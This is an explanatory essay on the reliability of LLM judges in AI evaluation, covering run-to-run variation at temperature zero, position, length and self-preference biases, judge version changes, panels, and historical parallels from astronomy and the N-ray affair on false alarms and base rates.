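Averaging repeated runs does not correct a mistake the grader makes every time. The chemistry grader misread the energy axis of one student's diagram as an extra electron and gave no credit for a correct answer. If it made that mistake on every run, the average would be just as wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examines this mix of high repeatability and bias in many judge models.

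Repeating one prompt also cannot show how much the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates this dependence from the randomness between identical calls, and warns that a judge may improve on one and get worse on the other. For example, a judge might choose response A every time under one set of instructions and response B every time under another with the same meaning.

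### Why a judge can vary at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every possible next token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so identical requests should produce identical replies.

On a provider's servers, they often do not. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, summarise the usual explanation, which they credit to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and the vLLM project, which develops software for running models. It works as follows:

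1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The software divides up its calculations differently for different batch sizes, so it may add the same numbers in a different order.
3. Computers round their results, so the order matters. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.
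4. These differences are tiny, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is higher.
5. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed token can lead to a different explanation and a different verdict.

The model behind a name may also change. An undated name usually points to the provider's current version. A dated name fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the provider can still change the software that runs the model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes unannounced model updates as the greatest threat to reproducibility at temperature zero.

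Some providers attach a "system fingerprint" to each reply, meant to identify the set-up that produced it. Zhu and Zhang found it a poor guide to stability. Mistral and Qwen returned no fingerprint. OpenAI's took 19 different values in one day, and replies that shared a fingerprint agreed no more often than replies that did not. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant while its rankings changed.

### Two preregistered tests of a judge's stability

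Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a model could tell from a partly finished solution that the final answer would be correct. They first had to show that their judge was stable, using thresholds they preregistered (fixed before collecting the data). The judge failed in both campaigns, so they never tested the original question.

In the first campaign, the judge saw part or all of a solution to an arithmetic problem and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. Each problem had four candidate solutions. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session and compared how the two sets of probabilities ranked the four candidates. They required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 and got 0.400. Of the 31 groups of candidates they could compare, 29 fell below the threshold.

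The probabilities themselves typically changed by only 0.0067 between repeats, well within the permitted 0.03. The rankings were not reproducible because the candidates were almost tied. In a typical group, the smallest gap between neighbouring candidates was about 0.0000000003, roughly 20 million times smaller than the typical change between repeats. Twelve of the 32 repeated groups contained exact ties.

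Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks produced these near-ties. In about 84% of the problems, the four candidates were either all correct or all wrong, so the judge had little to rank. They add that a judge may be more stable when the candidates clearly differ.

More runs would not have made the test pass. In a simulation with 500 samples per measurement (748,000 calls in total), the median rank correlation was only 0.566, and none of the 500 simulated repeats passed. Averaging can reveal a small difference between two candidates, but it cannot rank candidates that do not differ.

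In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten candidates at once. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests and repeated them at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to be identical, and 78% were. This criterion is strict because ten candidates form 45 pairs, and swapping any two neighbours counts as a failure. The top candidate was the same in 95% of cases, and 98.6% of pairs kept their order. An evaluator who uses only the winner would therefore see much less instability than one who uses the whole ranking.

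Zhu and Zhang repeated the requests five times on each of two days and found that median agreement was almost the same within a day (80.5%) as between days (80.0%). Over a further five days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%.

They had set both thresholds without first measuring what a judge could achieve, and they estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that a judge could meet neither. For the full ranking, a simulation suggests that if five rankings were combined into one, two such combined rankings would be identical 98% of the time. The simulation treats disagreements as swaps between neighbours in an otherwise settled order, so it may overestimate agreement when candidates are truly tied.

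### Four providers and a private server

Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests to models from four providers to find out whether the instability was specific to one. They also ran an openly available model on their own server, using software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. They tested this server when it was quiet and again while it handled eight other streams of requests.

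| Where the judge ran | Identical rankings, well-formed replies only | Identical rankings, malformed replies counted as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Mistral | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Own server, quiet | 98.7% | 92.8% |
| Own server, busy | 89.3% | 83.0% |

The provider figures are medians for same-day repeats. They do not show which provider's model judges best, and the models differed in capability.

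Zhu and Zhang report that, with malformed rankings excluded, load raised disagreement on their own server 8.4-fold, from 1.28% to 10.75%. Under their preregistered rule, which counts malformed rankings as disagreements, it rose about 2.4-fold, from 7.2% to 17.0%. Load clearly made the judge less stable, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the evaluator treats malformed rankings.

Load should have made no difference if the special software had worked as intended, so an evaluator who runs a judge privately still needs to test its repeatability under realistic load. The experiment used one model on one type of hardware. It shows that load can produce instability as large as the providers', but it does not show that load causes theirs.

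### How much run-to-run noise affects results

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured repeatability on more ordinary judging tasks. Two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the majority verdict, a share the paper calls the "flip rate". The noise was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of questions had rates above 20%.

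The flip rate is lower than the chance that two runs disagree. On a question with two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, two runs disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time.

Two features of the experiment probably raised the flip rate. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Their order also varied randomly between runs, so a preference for whichever came first would show up as inconsistency. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but the changing order may explain some of them.

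A single run of the judge matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A majority vote over three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and a vote over 11 runs about 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, a majority vote needed 15 runs to reach 90%. These percentages measure how often the result matches the judge's usual preference, which may itself be wrong.

When the same judges scored one response at a time, their scores for an unchanged response had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points on a 10-point scale. The repeatability coefficient is therefore about 1.7 points. The average gap between the two responses was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Reducing the coefficient to 0.36 on a single question would require averaging about 22 runs, and reducing it to 0.19 would require about 77.

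Rewording the judging instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 runs, so on closely balanced questions it could have changed by chance.

Noise on single items matters less when a benchmark averages over many of them. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) evaluated 39 language models for use in German public administration. To test their judge, GPT-4o Mini, they had it grade 200 stored replies ten times on each of four measures. The average scores varied between runs even at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, but their 95% intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

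The intervals are narrow because averaging over the 200 replies cancels most of the noise. On faithfulness, which measures whether an answer stays true to its source, one reply's score had a standard deviation of 0.043 across runs. Dividing by √200 gives a standard deviation of 0.003 for the average, so the interval should be about 0.012 wide, close to the 0.014 that Dalerci and colleagues report.

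That is precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not models ranked next to each other. The 39 models' overall performance scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.70, so neighbouring models were 0.007 apart on average. Published scores combine several measures, some of which do not use an LLM judge, so the judge's noise may affect the final ranking less than this comparison suggests. Dalerci and colleagues still advise readers to treat the rankings as broad tiers.

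Running GPT-4o Mini more times would solve only part of the problem. When three judge models graded the same replies, their scores varied two to four times as much as a single judge's scores did between runs.

### How caching can hide the noise

Some evaluation software saves a judge's reply and returns the saved copy when it receives the same request again. Ten runs then contain one verdict and nine copies of it, so the within-item standard deviation and the repeatability coefficient are both zero, however noisy the judge is.

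Response caching can make a grader look consistent by returning a stored reply when the same input is sent again. Prompt caching does not cause this problem, because the provider stores only its processing of the input and still generates a new reply. *A validity-guided workflow* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not cache responses at the time, but that researchers' own software, or a service between them and the provider, might.

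*A validity-guided workflow* recommends turning off response caching or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Turning off caching gives a cleaner test, because even a meaningless identifier changes the input and may cause some of the variation in verdicts.

### How often people contradict their earlier labels

People's consistency depends greatly on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an expert in Latin labelled the grammar of medieval documents. The same formulaic phrases came up again weeks or months apart. Across 286 repeated decisions, the expert gave the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and attached the word to the same place in the sentence every time. Familiar phrases are the easiest case, so these figures are an upper limit for the documents as a whole.

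Judgments of tone or meaning are less stable. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, and less than they did with the other annotator's new scores (0.678). The sample deliberately included texts on which they had originally disagreed, so their consistency looks worse than it would on typical texts. Their convergence also suggests that some of the changes came from a clearer shared understanding of the task, not just noise.

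A person can also be consistent in one part of a task and not in another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) compared how an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments on occasions months apart. The reader put the boundaries in much the same places but often labelled the segments differently. Models from three families did not show this pattern consistently.

*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) makes the most direct comparison between a person and a model. One human annotator and GPT-4o each labelled the topics of the same news texts twice, under the same instructions and without seeing their earlier labels. The study measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The person scored about 0.80 and GPT-4o 0.93.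 Relative to chance, the person therefore disagreed with their own earlier labels nearly three times as much as the model did (20% against 7%), though the comparison covers only one person and one task.

Other comparisons confuse a grader's consistency with agreement between graders. Yagubyan compares the judges' 86% agreement with their own majority verdicts to human figures of 81% and 66% from earlier studies. The human figures measure how often different people agree, so they can't be used to tell whether a person is more or less repeatable than a judge. The comparable figure for the judges is 76%, the share of questions on which the two models' majority verdicts agreed.

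The interval between gradings matters too. A person who labels a text again after two months may have forgotten the first label, learned from other texts or changed their standards. Evaluators often rerun an LLM judge within minutes, which tests only its short-term noise. For a fair comparison with a human grader, they would also have to rerun the judge after two months, using whatever model the provider then supplies under the same name.

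## Systematic differences between graders

### The personal equation

A grader that repeats its own verdicts perfectly may still differ consistently from other graders. Astronomers had this problem when they timed stars by the "eye and ear" method. An observer watched a star drift across wires in a telescope's eyepiece while listening to a clock, and estimated the fraction of a second at which the star crossed each wire. In August 1795, according to Chest of Books' *Personal Equation*, an old encyclopaedia entry, Nevil Maskelyne's assistant David Kinnebrook began to record these crossings half a second late. By 1796 his lag had grown to about 0.8 seconds. Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, assumed that his own times were correct and dismissed Kinnebrook, although he called him diligent and useful. Later astronomers trusted both men's observations equally.

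The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel later compared himself with other experienced observers and found that they differed too. He reported the error in 1823 but never called it the "personal equation", the name that later astronomers used (Hoffmann, 2007, *Constant differences*). Rogers, in *On the Variability of Personal Equation in Transit Observations*, defines an observer's absolute personal equation as the usual interval between the real transit and the recorded one. The relative personal equation of two observers is the difference between their absolute ones, and comparing the observers reveals only this difference. Maskelyne's records could therefore show that he and Kinnebrook differed by 0.8 seconds, but not which of them was wrong.

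Astronomers could correct for a known difference between observers by subtracting a constant. When Australian observatories set out to measure their longitudes more accurately in 1883, they sent the scientist Pietro Baracchi to each one to compare his timings with those of its main observer. Museums Victoria puts the typical differences at no more than a quarter to a third of a second. An uncorrected difference of a third of a second would misplace an observatory on the equator by about 155 metres, because the Earth's surface there turns that far in that time.

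The chronograph, which reached Europe in the mid-19th century, also reduced what the observer had to do. The observer pressed a key at the moment of transit, and the machine recorded the time. Observers no longer had to judge fractions of a second by ear, but they still pressed the key early or late. Christie's *Description of the Personal Equation Machine of the Royal Observatory, Greenwich* (1887) presented a device for measuring each observer's absolute error. Its designers also wanted to know whether the error changed with a star's brightness, speed and direction of movement.

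The historian Simon Schaffer argued in "Astronomers Mark Time" (1988) that most astronomers dealt competently with the personal equation by their own methods, and that only a few looked to Wilhelm Wundt for help. He was challenging the usual account, popularised by the psychologist Edwin Boring, in which the personal equation was a psychological problem that astronomers had to leave to Wundt's laboratory experiments on reaction times. On Schaffer's account, astronomers could manage an observer's error without first explaining its cause. Evaluators who use LLM judges can usually do the same.

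### When an offset cancels

A constant delay cancels from the interval between two stars that the same observer times, as a grader's general harshness does when it scores two chatbots. In this invented example, two graders score chatbots X and Y:

| | X | Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient grader** | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Harsh grader** | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If a lenient grader gives chatbot X a 6 and chatbot Y a 5, and a harsh grader gives them a 4 and a 3, X leads by one point with both graders. But if the harsh grader gives Y a 5 instead of a 3, that grader still scores X two points lower than the lenient grader does but scores Y the same, so Y leads by one point in the harsh grader's scores. Adding a constant to all the harsh grader's scores cannot restore X's lead. We also can't tell from these four scores which grader is at fault, because the lenient one may be favouring X.

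LLM judges produce both kinds of offset. In a nearly harmless case, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) used a Qwen judge and a Gemini judge to score the same 2,070 runs. Their scores differed in level, but their averages for each system set-up correlated at 0.95 to 0.99. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a Gemini judge scored descriptions by GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini 0.07 to 0.10 higher than a GPT-5.4 judge did, but scored Qwen's 0.01 lower. GPT-5.4's lead over Qwen was therefore 0.20 with the GPT-5.4 judge and 0.31 with the Gemini judge.

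Two graders' scores can correlate highly even when one grader scores higher than the other by a constant amount, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, also reports the average size of the gap between judge and human grades, and their agreement on who passes. Researchers can also be too quick to attribute disagreement to a constant offset. *Beyond Recall* (2026) attributes low agreement on absolute scores to Gemini judges that scored about one point higher than the others, and says that the rankings matched, but its rank correlations between pairs of judges fell as low as 0.29. Dalerci and colleagues found that their three judges agreed no better on the order of the replies than on the scores, so correcting for harshness would not have removed the disagreement.

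### Preference for the first response

Evaluators measure position bias by showing a judge each pair of responses in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. Net position bias is how far the win rate of the response shown first is from 50%. Flips that favour the first position and flips that favour the second cancel out in net position bias, but both count in the flip rate.

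Norman and colleagues tested 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. They set the temperature to zero and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning. On MT-Bench, net position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and 13 of the 21 judges were at or below 0.05. Flip rates averaged 9.9% among the 17 judges with repeated runs, compared with the 25% to 50% reported in studies from 2024 and 2025.

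Harder items produced more flips. On JudgeBench, 350 items with objectively correct answers, the average flip rate was 17.3%. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

Two judges had both a test–retest reliability above 0.95 and a net position bias above 0.10: Qwen 3 8B (0.992 and 0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988 and 0.125). This is what one would expect from a judge that steadily favours one position, although Norman and colleagues call it a paradox. High reliability doesn't imply bias, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a reliability of 0.958 and a bias of only 0.004.

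The exact sizes of the biases are less certain than the ranking of the judges. If a judge never declares a tie, its net bias cannot exceed half its flip rate, because a pair that flips can give the first position two wins instead of one. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 18.9% could therefore raise the first position's share of wins from 50% to at most 59.5%, a bias of about 0.095. Its published bias was 0.192, about twice that limit. Ties or a different method of calculation may explain the discrepancy.

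A flip rate can also be too high for noise alone to explain. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability p each time, whatever the order, its verdicts on the two orders will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall flip rate of 55.4% across 9,312 judgments from four families of openly available models, all from 2024. Gemma 2's rate was 78.8%. A judge that ignored content and chose the first response 88% of the time would flip about as often as Gemma 2.

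Averaging the two orders removes the net advantage of coming first, but it cannot recover the judge's preference when the two verdicts conflict. Awuni and colleagues counted each such pair as a tie, which discarded any real preference along with the position bias. With a judge like Gemma 2, most comparisons then carry no information about which response is better. An evaluator should therefore report the flip rate as well as the averaged result.

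### Preference for longer responses

Estimates of length preference depend heavily on how evaluators test for it. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They compare this with older reports that length and style explained 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts. Explaining 20% of the variance takes a correlation of about 0.45, so the new correlations are far smaller.

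A correlation cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality, because a longer response may also be more complete or more rambling. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, instead added the same innocuous text to responses from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs built to mislead judges. The measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for judges from the Chinese company MiniMax. One of these, MiniMax-M2.7, had a correlation of 0.0004 in Norman and colleagues' study. Length now seems to have little influence on verdicts about ordinary MT-Bench responses, but padding can still bias the same judge on harder pairs.

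### Preference for a model's own answers

The simplest test for self-preference compares the scores a judge gives its own responses with those it gives other models' responses. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), this gap ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Such gaps are weak evidence of bias, because a judge whose responses are better should score them higher. Once the study controlled for differences in response quality, the apparent self-preference disappeared.

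Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favour their own model family by having different judges assess the same responses. No judge saw its own output, only responses from other models in its family or from the other three families. Qwen responses received 62.0% of the available support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from the other judges, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. Comparing the Qwen judges' support for Qwen with their support for other families would have given a larger lift, 16.0 points, because Qwen's responses were the strongest. For Yi, whose responses were the weakest, that comparison would have given −0.4 points, although its lift on the same responses was also 7.6 points. The lift averaged 6.7 points across families and persisted when they controlled for human verdicts on quality.

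Familiarity may explain part of this lift. Each token of a response was about twice as predictable to a judge when the response came from the judge's own family. Controlling for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This does not establish that familiarity causes the lift, since a response's quality may itself make it more predictable to the judge.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) made a similar comparison with medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric left the effect in place for seven of the eight judges. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding this information would not have helped.

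Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested a different explanation, that judges choose their own bad answers because they cannot assess the question. Their method has three steps:

1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a competitor's, and measure how likely the judge is to choose its own.
2. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also loses to the competitor, and ask the judge again.
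3. Subtract the second probability from the first. What remains is the extra preference the judge has for its own answer.

On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers a 39.1% chance of winning, but only 6.8 points of that remained after the subtraction. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the self-preference results stayed statistically significant. The models were mostly small or old, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current judges.

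The medical study and Roytburg and colleagues' results can both be right because they measure different things. When a question is too hard for a judge, its vote may be close to random, so it has a good chance of choosing its own wrong answer, which a stronger outside judge would reject. Comparing the two judges counts this difference as self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues subtract it. Their correction matters for explaining why a judge errs, but it matters less for ranking systems because the judge's own model benefits in either case.

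Some recent judges show little preference for their own model's outputs. In the study of circuit explanations, the GPT-5.4 judge gave GPT-5.4's descriptions a lower score than the Gemini judge did. On a measure of task accuracy, each judge scored its own model 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the other judge did, but both ranked the four models in the same order.

### What agreement with people hides

Norman and colleagues also compared their judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, the judges matched people's choice of response 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.376 to 0.511. The average drop from raw agreement to kappa was 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench.

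They attribute the large drop on MT-Bench to chance agreement of about one third, since a verdict can be A, B or a tie, but that is too little to explain it. With chance agreement at one third, raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78, and they report about 0.48. Their raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa presumably includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all pairs, and much of the drop probably comes from judges failing to match people's ties.

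The drops from raw agreement to kappa are smaller on the other benchmarks largely because raw agreement is higher there. When two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1. A judge that agrees with people 94% of the time therefore has a kappa of 0.88, a drop of six points. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out when checking deliberately lopsided sets of human labels, where it can be very low despite high raw agreement.

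Judges' ranks on one benchmark poorly predicted their ranks on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Eleven judges moved by at least four places across the three benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three. Some of these moves mean little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differed by less than 0.01 on average. Near-ties alone don't explain Llama's fall, because its kappa dropped from 0.465 to 0.283 while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.489 to 0.875. MT-Bench records which response people prefer, while JudgeBench records which one is correct, and a judge may be much better at predicting preference than at spotting errors.

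### When only the judge changes

Yang and colleagues kept the responses and their labels fixed and changed only the judge. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also produced a significant gain on a sample of human votes from the website Chatbot Arena. None of the other 16 comparisons between neighbouring models remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

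Larger judges were not always more accurate. On PandaLM, a set of 894 general comparisons, Qwen3-32B scored 76.9% and Qwen3-1.7B scored 77.9%. Each of the three pairwise datasets also had a different best judge. These accuracy figures do not show how much a tested system's score would change with a different judge, because two equally accurate judges can make mistakes that favour different systems.

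Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the movement itself. They had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals, and each pair of versions behaved differently:

| Judge | What changed in the new version |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by about 0.33 standard deviations, for weak and strong proposals alike |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations for weak proposals and rose by 0.43 for strong ones |
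| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score |

The average change for Gemma was a fall of only 0.11 standard deviations, because two large shifts in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The new Mistral judge still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed that its scores had become useless.

Replacing the judge with a new version also changed which proposals ranked in the top 30%. Between 37% and 59% of that group turned over, but some of this was noise, because rerunning the same version changed the group too. Beyond that noise, the new version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

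### Anchoring scores to shared examples

Baracchi compared observers by having them time the same stars. Evaluators can do the same by having the old and new judges score a fixed set of examples, called anchors. If the new judge is always half a point harsher on the anchors, the evaluator adds half a point to that judge's later scores.

This worked only partly even for Qwen, whose offset was closest to constant. With at least 40 examples from the main set of proposals, a simple adjustment typically removed about 80% of the average gap. But even an adjustment fitted to the whole set explained less than 8% of the variation in the gap from one proposal to another. For Gemma, every adjustment that Zhang and Yang fitted to the anchors did worse than leaving the scores alone. A constant that corrected Gemma's scores for weak proposals would have made its scores for strong proposals less accurate.

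The anchors also have to resemble the material the judge will grade. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors and by 0.73 on the main set. Disagreement about which proposals cleared the cut-off fell from 33% to 19% after calibration on the anchors. Zhang and Yang suggest using about 200 judge calls to check whether the scale has collapsed or the order has changed before correcting the average. If the scale has collapsed, no adjustment can restore the missing differences, and the evaluator needs another judge.

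### Panels and shared errors

A panel of graders can reduce the effect of any one grader's preferences. If five graders are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same mistakes.

Yang and colleagues measured how far repeated votes from one judge shared their errors. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. A standard formula converts such a correlation, r, into an effective number of independent votes:

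effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 1.34. Yang and colleagues illustrate the lack of improvement with Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. That judge is a poor example of correlation preventing a gain, because it was wrong more often than right. Five independent votes, each with 46.3% accuracy, would have lowered accuracy to about 43%.

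Mixing different models helps, but they can share errors too. Yang and colleagues report that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, though they do not say by how much. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges assessed replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their majority vote agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for Gemini alone, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Using the panel would have protected an evaluator from the low agreement of Kimi alone, but it was no better than using Gemini alone.

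These results are compatible with Anand's finding that averaging several judges reduced their individual preferences for particular systems almost as much as theory predicts. Averaging reduces errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share. If every judge overrates a chatbot by 0.3 points, the panel's average is also 0.3 points too high, and comparing the judges' scores won't reveal the error.

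The choice of judges on a panel also affects its verdicts. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel drawn from four model families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, and 18.5% of the outcomes changed. They advise against letting any candidate's family dominate the panel.

A panel's judges can agree more with each other without giving better verdicts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), five judges scored the same items under original and clarified rubrics. With the clarified rubrics, they agreed more with each other but no more with human raters.

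## False alarms and the detection of rare behaviour

In the spring of 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after his home city of Nancy. Its only sign was a slight brightening of a small electric spark or a phosphorescent screen, which observers judged by eye in a darkened room. Hundreds of papers soon followed, according to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society. Researchers reported that N-rays passed through wood and metal but not water, and that rabbits, frogs and the human brain emitted them. Many other physicists saw nothing, and Blondlot's supporters answered that those physicists' eyes were not sensitive enough.

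Robert Wood, an American physicist who had also failed to see the rays, visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and tested the observers. Kook Science's *N ray* reproduces the letter he wrote to *Nature* about the visit. In one test, an observer watched a screen and tried to say when Wood's hand entered the path of the rays. The observer reported the screen turning bright and dark while Wood held his hand still. Blondlot also believed that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum with bright and dark points. Wood removed the prism in the dark, but the reported positions of the points did not change.

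Wood then asked which way round he had placed the prism, and the observers were wrong in all three trials. Someone guessing would have a one in eight chance of getting all three wrong, so that result alone proves little. Removing the prism gave stronger evidence, because the observers kept locating detailed features that the apparatus could no longer produce.

Photographs of the spark were also inconclusive. The experimenter built up two images, one with N-rays and one without, by shifting the plate by hand every five seconds. He knew which image was which, so he could have held the plate slightly longer on one side without noticing. Wood also estimated that the spark's own brightness fluctuated by 25%.

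A dispute between Cambridge and Vienna in the 1920s involved a similar problem. Physicists in both cities fired alpha particles at light elements and counted the protons that came out. Each proton made a faint flash, or scintillation, on a screen, and a person in a dark room counted the flashes. Hans Pettersson and Gerhard Kirsch in Vienna reported protons from many more elements, including carbon, than Ernest Rutherford and James Chadwick found in Cambridge. Kirsch and Pettersson acknowledged in *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch a-Partikeln* (April 1927) that the two laboratories' results contradicted each other considerably.

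The historian Stuewer (2013), in *The Joy of History*, reconstructed the end of the dispute from private letters. Chadwick went to Vienna in December 1927 and found that the three young women who did all the counting knew what each experiment was and what result their superiors expected. He left the apparatus alone but decided the order of the counts himself, and the women then found no evidence of protons from carbon. He did not suspect them of cheating. He asked the institute's director to drop the experiments without a public retraction. One of Pettersson's assistants later wrote that, as far as she knew, the laboratories had never resolved their differences.

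The observers' expectations were only part of the problem in Vienna. Pettersson and Kirsch thought that an observer could tell a proton from a scattered alpha particle by the brightness of its flash, while Rutherford held that the two could look equally bright. Some false alarms may therefore have been real flashes attributed to the wrong particle, an error that hiding the order of the counts does not prevent.

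### Trials known to contain no signal

A blank is a trial known to contain no signal. A chemist testing water for lead, for example, also runs a sample of pure water through the same bottles, reagents and instrument. Any lead reading from that sample comes from the procedure. In an AI evaluation, a blank is a transcript that careful readers have found free of the behaviour. A grader's false-positive rate is the share of blanks it flags, and its hit rate is the share of true cases it flags.

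A blank works only if the observer cannot recognise it. Wood complained that one demonstration made blank experiments impossible, because the room was light enough for the observer to see whether the supposed source of the rays was there. He proposed a better test with two sealed screens that looked the same, one containing wet paper, which should block N-rays, and the other dry paper. One person would change the screens and keep a record, while another took a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place.

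An evaluator can copy this design by mixing blanks among the ordinary transcripts and giving the grader the same instructions for all of them. The instructions should not presuppose the answer, as "identify the flattery in this reply" does. That prompt gives an LLM judge a cue about the expected result, much like the one the counters in Vienna had from knowing what their superiors expected.

Blanks measure only false alarms. A grader that never flags anything passes every blank, so the evaluator also needs transcripts known to contain the behaviour.

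### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Suppose an evaluator collects 10,000 transcripts, 0.1% of which contain a rare behaviour. The grader has a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour present** | 10 | 9 |
| **Behaviour absent** | 9,990 | about 100 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | about 109 |

Only one flag in twelve is correct. An evaluator who took the share of flagged cases as the behaviour's rate would report 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

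The same grader's flags are mostly correct when the behaviour is common. If 10% of the transcripts contained it, the grader would flag 900 real cases and 90 clean transcripts, so 91% of the flags would be real. This is one advantage of scenarios written to provoke a behaviour, like those the *Bloom* tool generates. But the rate measured in those scenarios may be far above the rate in ordinary use.

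### The decision threshold and the detection limit

An evaluator needs to know how many flags are enough to claim that the behaviour occurs at all. The American chemist Lloyd Currie addressed the equivalent question for chemical and radioactivity measurements in "Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination" (1968). Analysts were using "detection limit" inconsistently, and Currie separated two quantities they had confused.

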